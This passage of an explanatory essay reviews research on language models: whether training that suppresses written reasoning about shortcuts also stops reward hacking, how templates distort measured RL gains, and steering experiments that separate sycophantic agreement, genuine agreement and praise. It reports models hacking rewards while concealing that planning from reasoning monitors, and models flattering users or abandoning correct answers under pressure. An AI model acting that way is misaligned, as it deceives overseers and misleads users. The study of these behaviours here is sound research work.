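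The run shows only that a model can write much less about the shortcuts available in it without taking fewer of them. Written reasoning could still affect hacking. Some shortcuts may be simple enough to take without working them out in writing, but more complicated ones may require written planning. If training suppressed that planning, it could also prevent the hack.

How well the words indicate the behaviour probably also varies between models. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored very high on a test, created after the model's release, of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The better a model can do this, the less safely a developer can assume that training that rewards only the words or only the behaviour will preserve the link between them.

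### Does training one skill improve another?

Experiments on training could also settle whether improving a model's mathematics improves its other skills, which leaderboards do not show. They avoid one difficulty in the studies of vocabulary and reasoning in children, the need to adjust for initial differences, because two copies of a model start with exactly the same abilities.

But it can be hard to tell whether a skill has improved at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two models on five sets of mathematics problems, changing only the *template*, the standard text that surrounds each question. One template came from R1-Zero's training and another from the developers of the Qwen models. These are the average scores before any reinforcement learning:

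| | R1-Zero's template | Qwen's template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

The larger model solved more than a third of the problems or none of them, depending on the few lines of text in the template. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions brought the smaller model to about 40% whichever template it used. Its starting scores differed, so it gained about 32 points with R1-Zero's template and about 7 without a template. Most of the larger gain was recovered ability that the template had hidden.

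In the same study, the smaller model with Qwen's template did best after training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. This gain may not show transfer from easy to hard mathematics, because the untrained model could already solve a third of the hard problems when given the question alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the easy problems reinforced sound reasoning that the model already had and did not teach it new mathematics. Their results with R1-Zero's template, which suited the model badly, support this conclusion. With that template, training on a narrow set of questions left the model less accurate than training on a broad set did.

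What a model has already learned can also determine how much later training improves it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics hardly improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. After the researchers trained it further on mathematical text, the same kind of reinforcement learning helped much more. An experiment on a single model would therefore have suggested that reinforcement learning does little if that model was the original Llama, or a great deal if it was Qwen.

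These tests covered only mathematics, so they can't show whether training in mathematics makes a model better at programming or chemistry. A fair test would train some copies of a model on mathematics and others, as controls, for equally long on unrelated questions that require the same form of answer. If the copies trained on mathematics then did better than the controls at programming under several different templates, the improvement would be hard to attribute to format. The test would also need more than one base model, since Qwen and Llama respond so differently.

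### Steering flattery and agreement

Experimenters can also intervene on a network while it is working. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They studied three behaviours:

- *Sycophantic agreement*: the model repeats a user's false claim.
- *Genuine agreement*: the model repeats a user's true claim.
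- *Sycophantic praise*: the model flatters the user, for example by telling her that she is brilliant.

A user might write that she believes 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer a list of thousands of numbers, the *activations*, represents the text so far. The researchers averaged the activations over examples with a behaviour and over examples without it, then subtracted the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), which gives a direction for that behaviour. To *steer* the model, they added a multiple of this difference to the activations while it answered.

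In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a *cosine* of about 0.99 (1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles). The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering mostly changed the intended behaviour. These are the average changes across layers, in percentage points:

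| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Layers with a selective effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
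| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The last column counts layers where steering changed its target by at least three points and by at least three times as much as anything else. (Changes of less than one point in the other behaviours count as one point.)

The figures for agreement are less impressive than they look. Before steering, the models agreed with practically every true claim and practically no false ones, because of how the researchers had chosen the questions. They then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single dial for agreeableness would pass this test:

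| Setting of the dial | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 60% |
| Normal | 0% | 100% |
| High | 40% | 100% |

The dial changes only sycophantic agreement when turned up and only genuine agreement when turned down. In the same way, a single mental capacity produced a false double dissociation between an easy task and a hard one.

Vennemeyer and colleagues have better evidence from a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, which they did not filter to remove questions the model couldn't answer. Before steering, 49.8% of the replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. These ratios are harder to explain if a single variable controlled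 these behaviours, although the number of true claims in the data still limited how far genuine agreement could rise.

The separation was incomplete in longer conversations in which a user kept pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way about a quarter of a turn earlier, and steering towards genuine agreement had only a thirteenth of that effect. But the two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, with one increasing it by 0.14 and the other by 0.10.

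The case for treating praise and agreement as separate seems stronger, at least in the Qwen models. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering people shouldn't expect it to also stop agreeing with their mistakes.

### A direction that vanished

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a related direction and didn't find one. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, objected to the answers, and asked again. When the first answer had been right, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. The researchers wanted to know whether the activations just before the second reply showed that the model was about to give in.

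In a pilot with 52 exchanges, a direction separated the two outcomes with an *AUROC* of 0.81 on the questions used to find it, but only 0.53 on new questions. AUROC is the probability that an exchange in which the model gave in scores higher than one in which it did not, so guessing would give 0.5. With 1,536 numbers describing each of only 52 exchanges, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups formed at random.

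With more data, the best results on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. They also ran the method on shuffled labels to get a threshold for chance results. Qwen's result was barely above that threshold and Llama's was below it. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a strong direction where one existed.

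This result doesn't refute the steering experiments, which used larger models and a different behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested steering on examples they had not used to find their directions, and a direction that fitted only noise would be unlikely to change one behaviour so much more than the others. The two studies may also have looked for different kinds of information in the activations. A user's objections and the praise in a reply are already in the text, so detecting them should be easier than predicting what a model will do next.

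Aamir and Bin Adil did not steer either model, because they had planned to do so only if they found a usable direction. Their results therefore don't show that steering would have failed, or that the models lack any internal representation of giving in. Even a direction that predicts a behaviour need not control it. Genadi and colleagues, whom Aamir and Bin Adil cite, could detect sycophancy in several parts of a network but could steer it well only through a few components in the middle layers.

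Their simplest experiment, which involved no activations, may be the most informative about correlated behaviours. They objected in four ways, including a plain "are you sure?" and an appeal to the user's feelings:

| Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | Plain doubt | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.8% | 52.4% |

Qwen gave in more often than Llama to plain doubt but less often to an emotional appeal. This is a reversed association, so a general readiness to give in can't explain both rates by itself if it affects both models' answers in the same way. However, the models answered partly different questions, and the difference between them on plain doubt is small enough that it might be due to chance. The contrast within each model is firmer because it uses the same questions for both objections.

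### Several explanations of one network

Even successful steering may not reveal how a network produces a behaviour. Earlier researchers steered sycophancy with one direction, as if it were a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because the direction combined separate behaviours. If flattery lies along (1, 0) and agreement along (0, 1), a researcher who treats them as one behaviour will find something like (0.5, 0.5), and adding it will increase both.

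Very different directions can also have similar effects. Aamir and Bin Adil describe a study by Kelkar and colleagues, who steered models towards the character of a doubter or a careful critic. This achieved 68 to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a direction made for that purpose, although the two kinds of direction had little in common. A researcher who had tried only one kind could easily have concluded that it was the mechanism.

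The two kinds of agreement provide a sharper example. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat them as distinct behaviours with distinct representations. But suppose the network represents just two facts, whether the reply agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is true. There are four combinations, and we can work out the directions that the researchers' method would find if all four were equally common:

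| | Agrees | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the other three combinations | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Direction for sycophantic agreement | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the other three combinations | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Direction for genuine agreement | 2/3 | 2/3 |

These directions are exactly at right angles, even though both kinds of agreement use the same representation of agreeing. If the early layers represented only whether the reply agrees, the two directions in those layers would be the same. The cosines of 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 at layer 25 are therefore about what this account predicts.

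The researchers also removed one behaviour's direction from the activations and tested whether they could still detect the others. In the later layers they could, which is consistent with the account. We would expect this result whenever directions are at right angles.

The evidence supports at least two quantities, as Vennemeyer and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that each kind of agreement has its own quantity. Agreement and truth may each affect both kinds, as rate and caution each affect speed and accuracy in the diffusion model. One test would be to find a direction for truth from plain statements, with no user to agree with. If steering along it changed which claims the model agreed with, that would favour the account with a shared representation of agreeing.

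Sometimes even complete knowledge of a network leaves more than one explanation. Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, which should produce 1 if exactly one of them is on. It has two internal units:

| Inputs | Unit P | Unit Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On one explanation, P detects whether at least one input is on, Q detects whether both are, and the output is 1 when P is on and Q is off. On another, the two units form a single counter that goes from 0 to 2, and the output is 1 when the count is 1. Both explanations correctly describe every internal state and output that the inputs can produce.

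An experimenter could test the two explanations by switching Q on while P is off. The first explanation predicts an output of 0. The second predicts 1 if the count is the number of units that are on. But no input ever puts the network in this state, so someone defending the second explanation could reply that it was never meant to cover it. Strong steering raises the same problem in a large model. On the questions about misconceptions, Vennemeyer and colleagues added 32 times the difference between the averages, compared with 4 times in their main experiments. The larger the addition, the more likely it is to produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the less the model's response may reveal about how it normally works.
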